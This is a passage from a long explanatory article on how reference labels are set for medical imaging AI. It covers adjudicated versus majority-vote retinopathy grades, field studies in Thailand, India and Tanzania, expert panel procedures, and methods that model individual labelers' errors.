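Scoring against the vote overstated the accuracy of the two earlier versions, probably because they missed some of the same lesions as the voters. The final model scored equally well against the vote and the adjudicated grade. In the abstract of the published version, Krause and colleagues give the original model an AUC of 0.934 against the adjudicated grade, which would make its disadvantage slightly larger.

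The choice of reference mattered more for mild disease. The 2016 model shrank each photograph to 299 by 299 pixels, so a microaneurysm might cover one pixel or less. At 779 by 779 pixels, it covers about seven. When the team scored models against the adjudicated grades, higher resolution raised the AUC for mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984. When they scored them against the majority vote, the AUC rose by only about 0.01, because the voters had missed many of the microaneurysms and a model got no credit for finding them. A developer who had only the vote might have concluded that higher resolution was hardly worth the extra computing.

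Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with much of the improvement over the 2016 model. Their results don't isolate the set's effect, because the final model also had more training images, a newer network design and a more thorough search for good settings. The adjudicated images helped the team tell which of these changes worked, partly because scores measured against them varied less by chance.

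### Which of the doctors' errors were shared

A retina specialist reviewed the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the adjudicated grade and assigned a likely reason to each:

| Likely reason | Images | Ophthalmologists' grade too low | Ophthalmologists' grade too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 69 (36%) | 63 | 6 |
| Artifact confused with a lesion | 39 (20%) | 6 | 33 |
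| Microaneurysm confused with hemorrhage | 30 (16%) | 16 | 14 |
| Disagreement over the extent of the lesions | 26 (13%) | 9 | 17 |
| Uncertain whether a hemorrhage was present | 19 (10%) | 15 | 4 |

The errors in the remaining 10 images had rarer causes. All 193 errors remained after a vote of three doctors, but some types look more like shared errors than others. Missed microaneurysms almost always made the grade too low. Artifacts, such as dust on the lens, usually made it too high, and the same speck can appear in many photographs from one camera and mislead readers each time. Confusion between microaneurysms and hemorrhages went in both directions about equally often, so a model that learns from many such images could average out much of this error.

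The sensitivities also suggest that voting helped detect moderate or worse disease about as much as it would if the graders' errors were independent. If the three retina specialists had missed cases independently of each other, their majority vote would have found about 87% of all cases, and it found 88%. For the ophthalmologists, the expected figure was 85% and the actual figure was 84%.

Voting helped much less with mild disease, where microaneurysms are the only sign. Krause and colleagues put the individual doctors' sensitivity at 70% to 80%. If three readers each found 75% of cases and their errors were independent, their majority vote would find 84%. But the retina specialists' majority found only 76% of the eyes with mild or worse disease, and the ophthalmologists' majority found 74%. Most of the doctors were missing the same faint microaneurysms, and the retina specialists noticed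 them only when they reviewed the images again together.

The model found 97% of these eyes, with a specificity of 91.7%. A model should learn a mistake that most of its labelers make, so this result is surprising if they overlooked the same microaneurysms. The threshold probably explains it. Labelers who usually miss a faint microaneurysm may still call such an eye "mild" more often than an eye without one. The model would then give it a higher score, and a low enough threshold would separate the two. The team used the adjudicated tuning images to set that threshold.

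This works only if some labelers notice the lesion. If none ever did, an eye with a faint microaneurysm would get the same score as a clear eye, and no threshold could separate the two.

### Thailand's regional graders

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* tested the model of Krause and colleagues on a population it had not been trained on. It compared the model with the 13 people who grade photographs for Thailand's national screening program, one from each health region. Some were general ophthalmologists, and others were nurses or technicians. The comparison is therefore with working screeners, not with the people who labeled the model's training images.

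*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compares a model with human graders on 25,326 photographs. The model's sensitivity for moderate or worse disease was 96.8%, against 73.4% for the graders, and its specificity was 95.6%, against 98.0%. The graders' sensitivity ranged from 41% in one region to 91% in another. Among the 602 urgent cases (images with severe or proliferative disease), the graders would have failed to refer 73, compared with 20 for the model. Some of the model's misses were eyes with old laser scars or inactive scar tissue.

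Both scores were too high, because specialists had not reviewed most of the images on which the model and the grader agreed. The researchers had a panel check a random 5% of those images and used the result to estimate what full adjudication would have shown. The model's sensitivity fell to 86.2% and the graders' to 61.1%, because the estimate included disease that both had missed. The model's lead hardly changed, but the estimated share of cases it missed rose from about 3% to 14%.

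### Patients in the clinic

Later studies tested the system on patients as they came in for screening. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports its use with 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand. Regional retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure, and other retina specialists adjudicated the reference grades. The system's sensitivity for vision-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists.

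This is stronger evidence of an advantage than the 2018 test provided. The specificities were almost identical, at 95.4% and 95.5%, so a lower threshold cannot explain the difference in sensitivity. That difference was statistically significant, although the margins of error were wide. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues still described the system's performance as similar to retina specialists', and its overall accuracy was not significantly higher than theirs.

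Brant and colleagues summarize an earlier study in India, in which the model's sensitivity for moderate or worse disease was 89% to 93% in two groups of patients, depending on the version of the model. By 2025 the system had screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. Brant and colleagues took a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites and had three U.S. ophthalmologists adjudicate each photograph. On the gradable photographs, the system had 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity for severe or proliferative disease. It graded four such patients as moderate, which still led to a referral.

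The sample left out photographs on which the three ophthalmologists could not agree, and these may have been the hardest ones. The system rejected 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists, and it rejected nearly a third of those from patients over 60. The program refers patients with rejected photographs to a doctor, which protects them from missed disease but adds to the clinics' workload. The study shows that the system kept working after its release, but not whether it was better than the people it might replace, because no local grader read the same photographs.

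A model can also lose its advantage when the camera changes. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a commercial model, trained on photographs of dilated pupils, on photographs that field workers in India took with a handheld camera without dilating the pupil. The model's sensitivity for referable disease was only 72%, with 86% specificity. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* instead trained a model on photographs that field workers had taken with such a camera, and it reached 94% sensitivity and 96% specificity. Human graders had 90% sensitivity and 96% specificity when compared with each other. The two models had different test sets, but a gap this large suggests that the type of photograph matters a great deal.

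### Where retinal screening stands in 2026

England's screening program produces more than 12 million retinal images a year that need human grading, according to Eyes On Eyecare's *Study demonstrates accuracy of new platform for comparing AI-based DR screening systems* (2026). In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested several automated systems in that program and reported high sensitivity for medium- and high-risk disease and similar performance across population groups. They recommend using the systems to sort images before human grading, so that people examine the ones most likely to show disease.

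Automated retinopathy screening was still rare in the United States from 2019 to 2023. Brant and colleagues cite a database of 107 million patients that recorded only 3,440 uses of the billing code for such screening in those years.

A randomized trial in Tanzania tested whether automated grading gets more patients to a specialist. Researchers assigned 2,378 people at 24 hospitals to AI-supported or standard screening. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that among those with referable retinopathy, 35.9% of the AI group saw a specialist within eight weeks, against 18.2% of the standard group. Those who attended waited an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the standard group, according to *AI辅助筛查有助于糖尿病患者及时接受眼科诊疗* (2026) on the Chinese news site 焦作网. The researchers think faster results may explain part of the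 difference. The AI system gave its result immediately, so staff could advise the patient in person, while people in the standard group often waited weeks for a phone call.

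## How expert panels settle the right answer

When researchers have no biopsy or follow-up to check against, they usually ask a panel of experts for the right answer. There is no fixed rule for how the panel should reach it, and Mermel notes that opinion and practice decide what counts as a reference standard. The panel's method can change a model's score. In the retinal test of Krause and colleagues, three specialists found more disease by discussing the photographs than by voting on them.

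### Voting, arbitration and discussion

The reference that takes the least work is one senior reader's answer, because each image is read only once. All of that reader's mistakes go into the reference, and without a second opinion the researchers can't tell which answers are doubtful.

A majority vote among three readers removes a mistake that only one of them makes, but it also overrules a reader who alone noticed something real. On a scale with several grades, three readers can give three different answers, which leaves no majority. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* had three ophthalmologists grade 1,001 eyes and discarded any eye that got three different grades. Those were probably among the hardest eyes to grade, so scores on the rest would overstate the accuracy of both doctors and models.

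In arbitration, two graders work independently and a third settles their disagreements. *Comparison of Standard 7-Field, Clarus, and Optos Ultrawidefield Imaging Systems* describes how the Wisconsin Reading Center does this for retinal images. If the first two graders differ by even one step on the severity scale, a senior grader's answer becomes final.

On a yes-or-no question, arbitration by an equally skilled, independent reader gives the same result as a vote of three, because a third vote matters only when the first two readers disagree. Suppose each reader gets 20% of images wrong and their errors are independent. The first two are both wrong on 4% of images and disagree on 32%. The arbiter gets a fifth of the disagreements wrong, which is 6.4% of all images, so the total error rate is 10.4%. A three-reader vote has the same error rate but takes 3 readings per image, while arbitration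 takes an average of 2.32. A more accurate arbiter would lower the error rate, but not below 4%, because the images that both readers got wrong never reach the arbiter.

In a discussion, readers see each other's answers and look at the image again, so one reader can persuade the other two. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) shows a chest X-ray on which most of a panel first judged the heart to be normal. The dissenting reader measured the heart's width against the chest's, and the others changed their minds. But if all the members make the same mistake, it usually doesn't come up for discussion.

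*Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (Domalpally, Trane and colleagues, 2018) tested how repeatable three of these procedures are. Readers with more than ten years' experience graded 129 eyes by single reading, majority vote and arbitration, and the team then repeated each procedure from the start. Agreement between the two runs (weighted kappa) was above 0.8 for all three and highest for the majority vote. However, the majority vote left 11% of eyes without a usable grade, compared with 1.5% for the other two, so the team recommends arbitration. Readers this experienced may agree with each other more than most doctors would.

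### Five panels and 499 retinal photographs

Discussion takes more of the experts' time, and a second panel might still settle on different answers. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019), Ali, Basham and colleagues had five separate panels of three retina specialists adjudicate the same 499 photographs. One panel followed an earlier in-person procedure. Two panels used an online tool that passed each disputed photograph from one specialist to the next until they agreed. The other two used the tool with a checklist of features to grade.

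The two panels that used only the tool agreed with the in-person panel at quadratic-weighted kappas of 0.948 and 0.943. The two checklist panels had the lowest and highest kappas of the four, 0.921 and 0.963. Which specialists were on a panel therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as which procedure they followed, though two panels per procedure are too few to be sure. Quadratic weighting penalizes one-step differences only lightly, so the panels could still have disagreed on a fair number of borderline eyes.

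Ali and colleagues measured efficiency by the number of review rounds, not hours or fees. The checklist panels needed fewer rounds, which saved the specialists time. The specialists could also work whenever they were free, with no meeting to schedule.

### Two panels of radiologists

Disagreement between panels limits how far anyone can trust a single panel. If two panels give different answers to 10% of yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 5%. It could be much higher, because both panels may also be wrong on questions where they agree.

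Chest X-rays gave much less reassuring results than retinal photographs. Duggan and colleagues had two panels, with no members in common, read 1,100 chest X-rays from five Indian hospitals. Three radiologists from each panel read every image alone and then discussed their disagreements online for up to two rounds. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In the third column, a panel's answer is "yes" if any of its three readers said yes.

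| Finding | Two single readers | Two majority votes | Any reader says yes | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity (a clouded area of lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs), moderate or worse | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
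| Nodule (a small round spot) | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Readers disagreed about fractures because some had overlooked a subtle break. Once one reader pointed it out, the others usually accepted it, and the first panel eventually labeled every disputed fracture "present". Marking a fracture as present if any reader saw one worked just as well as discussion, and required three readings per image instead of as many as nine.

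Edema is a different problem, because readers may see the same faint haze and disagree about whether it is enough to count. Discussion improved agreement between the two panels, but it remained poor. On nodules, discussion made agreement slightly worse, partly because one panel often settled on "possible", which the researchers counted as a yes. The two panels came to opposite conclusions after discussing one X-ray with a suspected pneumothorax.

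Discussion settled 88% of disagreements within two rounds, so the members of each panel mostly agreed in the end. But one panel still reported disease more often than the other for every finding except fractures, marking 25 to 66 more images as positive depending on the finding. A model that matched the panel that reported less disease would appear to miss cases if researchers scored it against the other panel.

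### When the answer depends on who votes

The same problem affects CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford that is one of the most widely used tests for chest X-ray models. *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019) reports that eight radiologists labeled the 500 test images for 14 findings, and that the reference is the majority vote of five of them, chosen at random.

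Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, drew other panels from the same eight radiologists and compared the resulting answers. Agreement was above 90% for pneumothorax and for support devices such as tubes, but low for pneumonia and for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. For those two findings, the answer counted as correct can depend on which five radiologists vote.

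There are 56 ways to choose five radiologists from eight. If four of the eight see pneumonia, 28 of the 56 possible panels say yes by majority vote. If three see it, 10 panels still say yes. The choice of panel makes no difference when at most two or at least six of the eight see it. Any two of these panels share at least two members, so comparing them probably understates how much two unrelated panels would disagree.

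The figure for pneumothorax may be consistent with the alpha of 0.37 for single readers in the other study, though it looks much better. Most X-rays show no pneumothorax, and agreement on those counts too. If two readers each report it in 5 of 100 X-rays and agree on only 2 of them, they still agree on 94% of the images, but their kappa is 0.37.

Abdalla and Fine recommend that developers publish such measures of label noise alongside their reference and, where suitable, use "soft" labels, such as "five of eight said yes", instead of a single answer. The radiologists also had no patient history or earlier scans. Doctors normally diagnose pneumonia using symptoms and blood tests as well, so some of the disagreement may have arisen because the image alone didn't contain enough information for a diagnosis.

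### How a panel can favor one side

Doctors who help set the reference answers have an advantage when researchers score them against those answers. Suppose three panel members each get 80% of yes-or-no images right, with independent errors. Each agrees with the panel's majority vote on 84% of images, because their own vote counts toward it. An equally accurate doctor or model outside the panel would agree with the vote on only 74%. The model would therefore seem ten points worse than the panel members, even though it is just as accurate.

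The simplest remedy is to compare the model with experts who were not on the panel. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* did this with four radiologists. When there are too few experts for that, researchers can leave out one panel member at a time and score both that reader and the model against the rest. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) does this with three dermatologists. The method requires each dermatologist's own list of diagnoses, and the researchers could reconstruct all three lists for only 78 of 318 suitable cases. Those 78 were more ambiguous than the other 240, so the scores may be lower than they would be on typical cases.

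The model has an advantage if its output helps set the reference. In discrepant analysis, researchers accept any answer on which the new test and an older one agree, and send only disagreements to an arbiter. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) examines this procedure mathematically. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 diseased eyes, a grader finds 80, and the arbiter is perfect. If the misses are independent, the model and the grader both miss about 2 of the same eyes. Those eyes count as healthy, so, ignoring false alarms, the model's measured sensitivity is 90 out of 98, or 92%. If the grader instead misses all 10 eyes that the model missed, the measured sensitivity is 100%.

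*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a Thai study, used this shortcut for images its specialists did not review. Even a panel that reviews every image might lean toward the model's answer if members see that answer before giving their own.

A senior or forceful member can also sway a panel. Duggan and colleagues hid the readers' identities from each other, had them argue in written comments, and changed the order in which they answered in each round. They did not run a panel with names showing, so we can't easily tell how much this helped. The close match between the in-person and remote retinal panels suggests that meeting face to face did not distort those grades much.

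None of these precautions adds information to the image. A panel that reads the same X-ray as everyone else can't find a tumor hidden behind the heart. For nodules, Duggan and colleagues suggest that researchers may need another kind of scan. Biopsy or follow-up can also settle some questions that a panel can't.

### Scoring without a single right answer

Some researchers no longer choose one answer per image. *Discrepancy Ratio* (Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, ICLR 2020) compares a model's disagreement with experts to the experts' disagreement with each other. *Learn2Agree* (2021) uses agreement instead. It applies a function to each agreement score (kappa) that brings the scores closer together, then divides the model's average score with the experts by the average score between pairs of experts. A result above 1 means that the model does better than the average expert.

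If agreement is measured as a plain percentage, any two experts who are each right on 80% of yes-or-no images and make independent errors agree on 68% of them. A model with the same accuracy and independent errors also agrees with each expert on 68%, so the ratio of model-expert agreement to expert-expert agreement is 1. A perfect model agrees with each expert on 80%, for a ratio of 1.18.

The ratio can be misleading when experts share mistakes. Suppose all the experts mislabel the same 5% of images, so that pairs now agree on 69.6%. A perfect model agrees with each expert on 76% of images and gets a ratio of 1.09. A model that repeats the shared mistakes but is otherwise perfect agrees on 81% and gets 1.16, so the less accurate model scores higher. Daks and colleagues report that their models beat the best experts on their measure in two medical imaging datasets. That is good evidence that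 the models avoided individual experts' errors, but not the errors all the experts shared.

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) keep the experts' uncertainty in the reference. Dermatologists labeled photographs of skin conditions with ranked lists of possible diagnoses, chosen from 419. For one photograph, the leading candidates in six dermatologists' lists were hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The usual method gives a diagnosis 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third. If tied diagnoses each get full points, hemangioma has 3.5 points and melanoma about 3.3, so the reference is hemangioma and leaves out melanoma.

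Two models each suggested three diagnoses for this photograph. Both included hemangioma, but only model B included melanoma. By the usual method, both are right. Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to draw many sets of probabilities for the diagnoses, all consistent with the six lists, and checked how often each model's suggestions included the most probable diagnosis. Model A's included it in 70% of the draws and model B's in 100%. With a second statistical model, the figures were 52% and 99%.

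A difference like this can reverse a ranking. In a test with four photographs like this one and a fifth, straightforward one that only model A gets right, the usual method gives A 100% and B 80%. With the uncertainty counted, A gets (4 × 0.7 + 1) / 5, or 76%, and B still gets 80%. In the actual dataset, the ranking of four models changed when Stutz and colleagues asked for the two or three most probable diagnoses instead of only the first. At least a quarter of the cases had a seriously uncertain answer, and a model's accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points depending on which plausible answers the researchers drew.

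Someone has to decide how much the method should trust the dermatologists, and the scores change with that choice. If all six confidently agree on the wrong diagnosis, the method will treat that diagnosis as nearly certain. But it doesn't count all disagreement as error. When two other dermatologists looked at some of the most disputed cases, they attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs, and only a little to mistakes by the labelers.

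When experts are closely divided on a case, accuracy is a poor measure of skill. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the reference answer is uncertain enough, an expert may score no better than someone answering at random. For example, if experts split evenly on a yes-or-no question, another expert from the same group will match the panel's answer about half the time, the same rate as random guessing.

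Better models may concentrate their errors in the cases that experts dispute. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) studied programs that check whether a surgeon can see the anatomy well enough to cut safely during gallbladder removal. The researchers set each program's threshold so that it wrongly confirmed the view in 10% of the images where the reference said it was inadequate. A program that guessed would make these errors at the same rate on disputed and undisputed images. In the study's statistical model, an ideal program would wrongly confirm about 30% of the disputed images but only about 2% of the undisputed ones. Among eleven real programs, those that performed better overall also tended to wrongly confirm more of the disputed images, with a rank correlation of 0.89, although the margin of error just included zero. Some experts had accepted the view in those disputed images, so a different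 panel might have counted some of the false confirmations as correct.

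## Training a model to predict each doctor separately

When several doctors have labeled an image, developers usually combine their answers into a vote or an average before training. This removes the record of who gave which answer, which is useful if doctors have consistent habits. In Google's retinal data, doctors agreed with their own earlier grades more often than with each other's (70.7% against 55.4%), which suggests that some of their disagreement comes from lasting differences rather than momentary slips. For example, one doctor may call most borderline images moderate while another calls them mild. A model that keeps track of who gave each label can learn these differences and correct for them.

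### Estimating each labeler's error rates

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes an early method that is still in common use. The method keeps a table for each labeler of how often they give each possible grade to images of each true grade. On the five-step retinopathy scale, each table has 25 entries, and a strict grader's table would show many mild images graded as moderate.

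With the true grades in hand, anyone could fill in the tables by counting. With the tables in hand, anyone could work out the most probable grade for each image. At the start no one has either, so the method estimates them in turn:

1. Take a provisional answer for each image, such as the majority vote.
2. Compare each labeler's answers with the provisional ones and fill in the tables.
3. Use the tables to recalculate how probable each answer is for each image.
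4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three readers give yes-or-no answers on 1,000 images, half of them diseased. Reader A is right on 95% and readers B and C on 70%, equally often for diseased and healthy images, but no one knows this. If their errors are independent, all three will agree on about 470 images. A will be outvoted on 110, B on 210 and C on 210. The method starts by counting how often each reader sides with the majority, which makes A look only a little better than the others. Each round then changes the estimates:

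| | Estimated accuracy of A | Estimated accuracy of B and C | Chance that A is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| Second round | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| Third round | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Final values | 95% | 70% | 78% |

The method ends up giving A's answer even when B and C both disagree, so it is right on 95% of images, compared with 89% for the majority vote. It can identify A as the best reader because A agrees with each of the others on 680 images, while B and C agree with each other on only 580. If the readers' errors are independent, the one who agrees most with the others is the most accurate.

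Dawid and Skene's data came from anesthetists who rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic reanalyzed the ratings with a modern version of the method in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2023). Most of the estimated errors were off by one step on the scale, and the combined rating was almost certain for all but five patients. That certainty depends on the assumption that the anesthetists erred independently.

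### When two labelers share a mistake

Suppose instead that three readers, A, B and C, are each right on 80% of images, but A and B are both wrong on the same 10%. All other errors are independent. A and B now agree with each other on 82% of images, and each agrees with C on only 68%. The method treats the extra agreement as evidence of skill, so it estimates that A and B are 90% accurate and C is 72% accurate. When C disagrees with both of them, the method gives C a 3% chance of being right, when the true chance is 38%.

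Pullin and colleagues include a dental dataset where this could matter. Five dentists looked for decay in X-rays of 3,689 teeth, and on 789 of them only the fifth dentist reported any. According to the fitted model, the first four dentists were very accurate on healthy teeth and less so on decayed ones, while the fifth was much better at recognizing decay than healthy teeth. The model therefore treats many of the 789 reports as false alarms. It may be right, but the votes could look much the same if the first four dentists had all overlooked the same early decay, so someone would have to examine the teeth to find out.

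Even when each labeler's true error rates are known, combining their labels can give the wrong answer if the calculation assumes that they make mistakes independently. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three language models as labelers, two of which usually agree, including on mistakes. For one pattern of votes, a calculation that uses the correct error rates but assumes independence gives "yes" a probability of 97%. Including the dependence lowers it to about 4%.

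Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when they compare several imperfect tests for a disease. Severe cases are easier for every test to detect, so the tests tend to miss the same mild ones. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated 500 patients and five tests, and found that assuming independence gave biased estimates whenever some of the tests erred together. They recommend always allowing for dependence, since this reduces precision only slightly. In their simulations, though, the fifth test resembled a bacterial culture and erred independently of the other four. In imaging, a biopsy could serve as the independent test better than another reader of the same image. Allowing for dependence is also harder when no one knows which tests err together, a case that Okkaoglu, Welton and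 colleagues (2026) examine in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*.

### One network with 31 outputs

Dawid and Skene's method uses only the labels, not the images. Guan and colleagues, whose digit experiment showed that a network can outperform its labels, instead trained a network to predict individual doctors' grades from retinal photographs. They used 126,522 photographs graded by 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees. The network had a separate output for each of the 30 ophthalmologists who had graded at least 1,000 photographs. The team treated everyone else as a single composite doctor, because fewer than 1,000 photographs would be too few to learn one person's grading habits.

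Each of the network's 31 outputs predicts which of the five grades one doctor would give, and all of them use the same analysis of the image. If doctors 4, 9 and 20 graded a photograph, training on it adjusts only their three outputs and the shared part of the network. For a new photograph, the network averages all 31 predictions. The average estimates the grade a panel of all 31 doctors would give, although only a few of them graded any one training photograph.

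Separate outputs help when different doctors grade different images. If a doctor who tends to give high grades graded most of the photographs from one clinic, a network trained on average labels might learn to give higher grades to any photograph from that clinic's camera. A network with separate outputs can attribute the high grades to the doctor, as long as other doctors graded some of the clinic's photographs.

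The team then froze the 31 outputs and learned how much weight to give each one, which required no new labels. For each training photograph, the network had to match the average grade from the doctors who had graded it, using only the outputs that modeled the other doctors. An output gained weight if it predicted other doctors' grades well, and also if its errors differed from those of the other outputs, because it then improved the average more.

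Guan and colleagues tested the networks on 3,547 photographs with grades adjudicated by three retina specialists. They removed from the training data all grades by doctors who had also graded test photographs. Each figure below is an average over ten training runs:

| Training method | Wrong grade, five-step scale | Specificity at 97% sensitivity, moderate or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the doctors' labels | 23.83% | 79.60% |
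| Labels re-estimated with a Dawid-Skene style method | 23.74% | 79.97% |
| 31 outputs, equal weights | 21.86% | 81.81% |
| 31 outputs, one learned weight per doctor | 20.58% | 82.69% |
| 31 outputs, weights that depend on the image | 20.63% | 82.46% |

The best version gave about 115 fewer wrong grades than the network trained on averages. Re-estimating the labels first hardly helped, perhaps because it again reduced each photograph's grades to one label and made no use of the image. Weights that varied with the image were meant to favor, for example, a doctor who was especially good with photographs from a certain camera, but they did slightly worse than fixed weights. Guan and colleagues think varying the weights might help in a group of doctors with more varied skills and working conditions.

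Training the ordinary network on all five grades, instead of a yes-or-no label for moderate disease, was a simpler change and improved specificity more. At 97% sensitivity, specificity rose from 63.12% to 79.60%. Developers often already have both the exact grades and the doctors' names but throw them away.

Modeling the doctors separately helped much less on the validation photographs, where the reference was the ordinary doctors' own grades and the error fell only from 9.71% to 9.35%. Those photographs were easier, since nearly three-quarters showed no retinopathy, but correcting the doctors' habits also improves a network's score less when the reference contains those same habits. The study does not report how the doctors themselves would have scored on the adjudicated photographs, so it does not establish that the network outperformed them, only that it made better use of their labels.

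### Learning the error tables inside the network

A weighted average can reduce an unreliable labeler's influence but can't correct that labeler's mistakes. If someone consistently swaps two categories, anyone who knows about the swap can still learn from their labels. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) use this idea in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, which combines a network with tables like those of Dawid and Skene, usually called confusion matrices. The network predicts the true answer, and each labeler's table converts that prediction into the label the person would probably give. Training adjusts the network and the tables together so that the converted predictions match the labels.

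The network and the tables can fit the labels equally well whether the labeler's errors are recorded in the table or learned by the network. If a labeler is right 80% of the time, for example, the network could predict the truth while the table records 20% errors, or the network could imitate the labeler's mistakes while the table records no errors. Tanno and colleagues therefore added a penalty that favors tables with more errors, which makes each labeler look as unreliable as the labels allow. They proved that this recovers the true tables if, averaged over the labelers, they give each label to a larger share of the images it is correct for than of the images in any other category.

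In their tests with simulated labelers, accuracy dropped steeply once that condition no longer held. Five labelers of handwritten digits each had a particular wrong answer for each digit, which they gave whenever they were not right. Suppose two of the five mislabel 7s as 1s. If every labeler is right 30% of the time, the label 1 goes to 30% of the 1s and to 2/5 × 70%, or 28%, of the 7s, so the condition barely holds. If every labeler is right only 25% of the time, the label 1 goes to 25% of the 1s and to 2/5 × 75%, or 30%, of the 7s, so the condition fails.

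Above that point the method worked well. In a test with everyday photographs in ten categories, four simulated labelers were right 45% of the time on average, and one of them had the names of the categories wrong. With one label per photograph, an ordinary network reached 36.0% accuracy, below the labelers' average. Guan and colleagues' weighted network reached 58.0%, and Tanno and colleagues' network reached 77.7%. The tables accounted for most of the improvement, since Tanno and colleagues' network still reached 76.3% without the penalty. The simulation suited the method, because the labelers' errors were independent and depended only on the category.

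Tanno and colleagues also trained on 240,000 heart ultrasound images, which six less experienced sonographers and two nonexperts had sorted by the view of the heart they showed. The reference labels came from the three most experienced sonographers, on images where all three agreed. The learned tables separated the nonexperts from the professionals and identified two views that even professionals often confuse. The network was more accurate than the alternatives, though requiring three experts to agree probably removed many of the hardest images.

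Using a single table for each labeler means assuming that every image in a category is equally easy to mislabel. This assumption is wrong for much of medicine because, as Tanno and colleagues acknowledge, most disagreement arises on difficult images.

### Several outlines instead of one answer

Some researchers model individual labelers to preserve their disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on text labeling, groups Guan and colleagues' network with models that treat disagreement as a signal instead of noise. In medical imaging, this approach is common in segmentation, where a reader outlines an organ or lesion. Experts often draw a blurred edge in different places, and there may be no way to tell whose outline is right.

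*Probabilistic Modeling of Multi-rater Medical Image Segmentation for Diversity and Personalization* (2025) compares models that produce several plausible outlines for one image. On its distance measure, where 0 means identical, two experts' outlines were 0.295 apart on average, compared with 0.187 for outlines from the paper's own model, ProSeg, and 0.221 for those from an earlier model, D-Persona. Two methods based on confusion matrices scored 0 because each always produced the same outline for a given image. Their outlines were about as close to the experts' as the other models' were (0.33, compared with 0.35 and 0.36), but did not show that the experts disagreed.

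In the same paper, the researchers trained a separate network on each expert's outlines. Experts who drew similar outlines produced networks that scored similarly, which shows how closely a network copies the expert it learned from. *Learning from Disagreement* (2025) models the image and each labeler's tendencies together, because how a person draws an edge depends on both. This avoids assuming that a labeler makes the same errors on every image, but a range of plausible outlines still doesn't show which one is correct.

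### Four pathologists and a plain vote

Modeling labelers separately doesn't always help when they are about equally good. For *CytoCrowd* (Si, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), four pathologists, each with over ten years' experience, marked and classified objects in 446 microscope images of cells. A senior pathologist then reviewed all 14,579 annotations to produce a reference set of 6,402 objects. The four often disagreed about whether there was anything to mark. Only 11% of the cells were marked by all four, and 35% were marked by just one.

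For objects that were located correctly, the majority vote matched the reference category 90.3% of the time and the Dawid-Skene method 89.3%. Four other ways of combining the labels scored between 85.5% and 89.6%. Si and colleagues suggest that the experts were all so reliable that the more complex methods had little to correct.

The number of categories may also have hurt the Dawid-Skene method. With 34 categories, each pathologist's table has 1,156 entries, but the pathologists averaged only about 3,600 annotations each, roughly three per entry. The reference may have favored the vote too, because the senior pathologist saw the four pathologists' annotations before deciding. Si and colleagues note that relying on one expert could introduce bias and suggest adding biopsy-verified labels.

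### A bias that every reader has

Hibi and colleagues (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, tested whether a network can overcome biased labels without knowing who gave them. They took 1,000 children's chest X-rays, half of them with pneumonia, and changed 5% to 25% of the labels to imitate readers' mistakes. Some tests changed only healthy labels to pneumonia, some only pneumonia labels to healthy, and some a mixture of both. An ordinary network had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.79. A network penalized for giving different answers to two flipped versions of the same X-ray had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.84.

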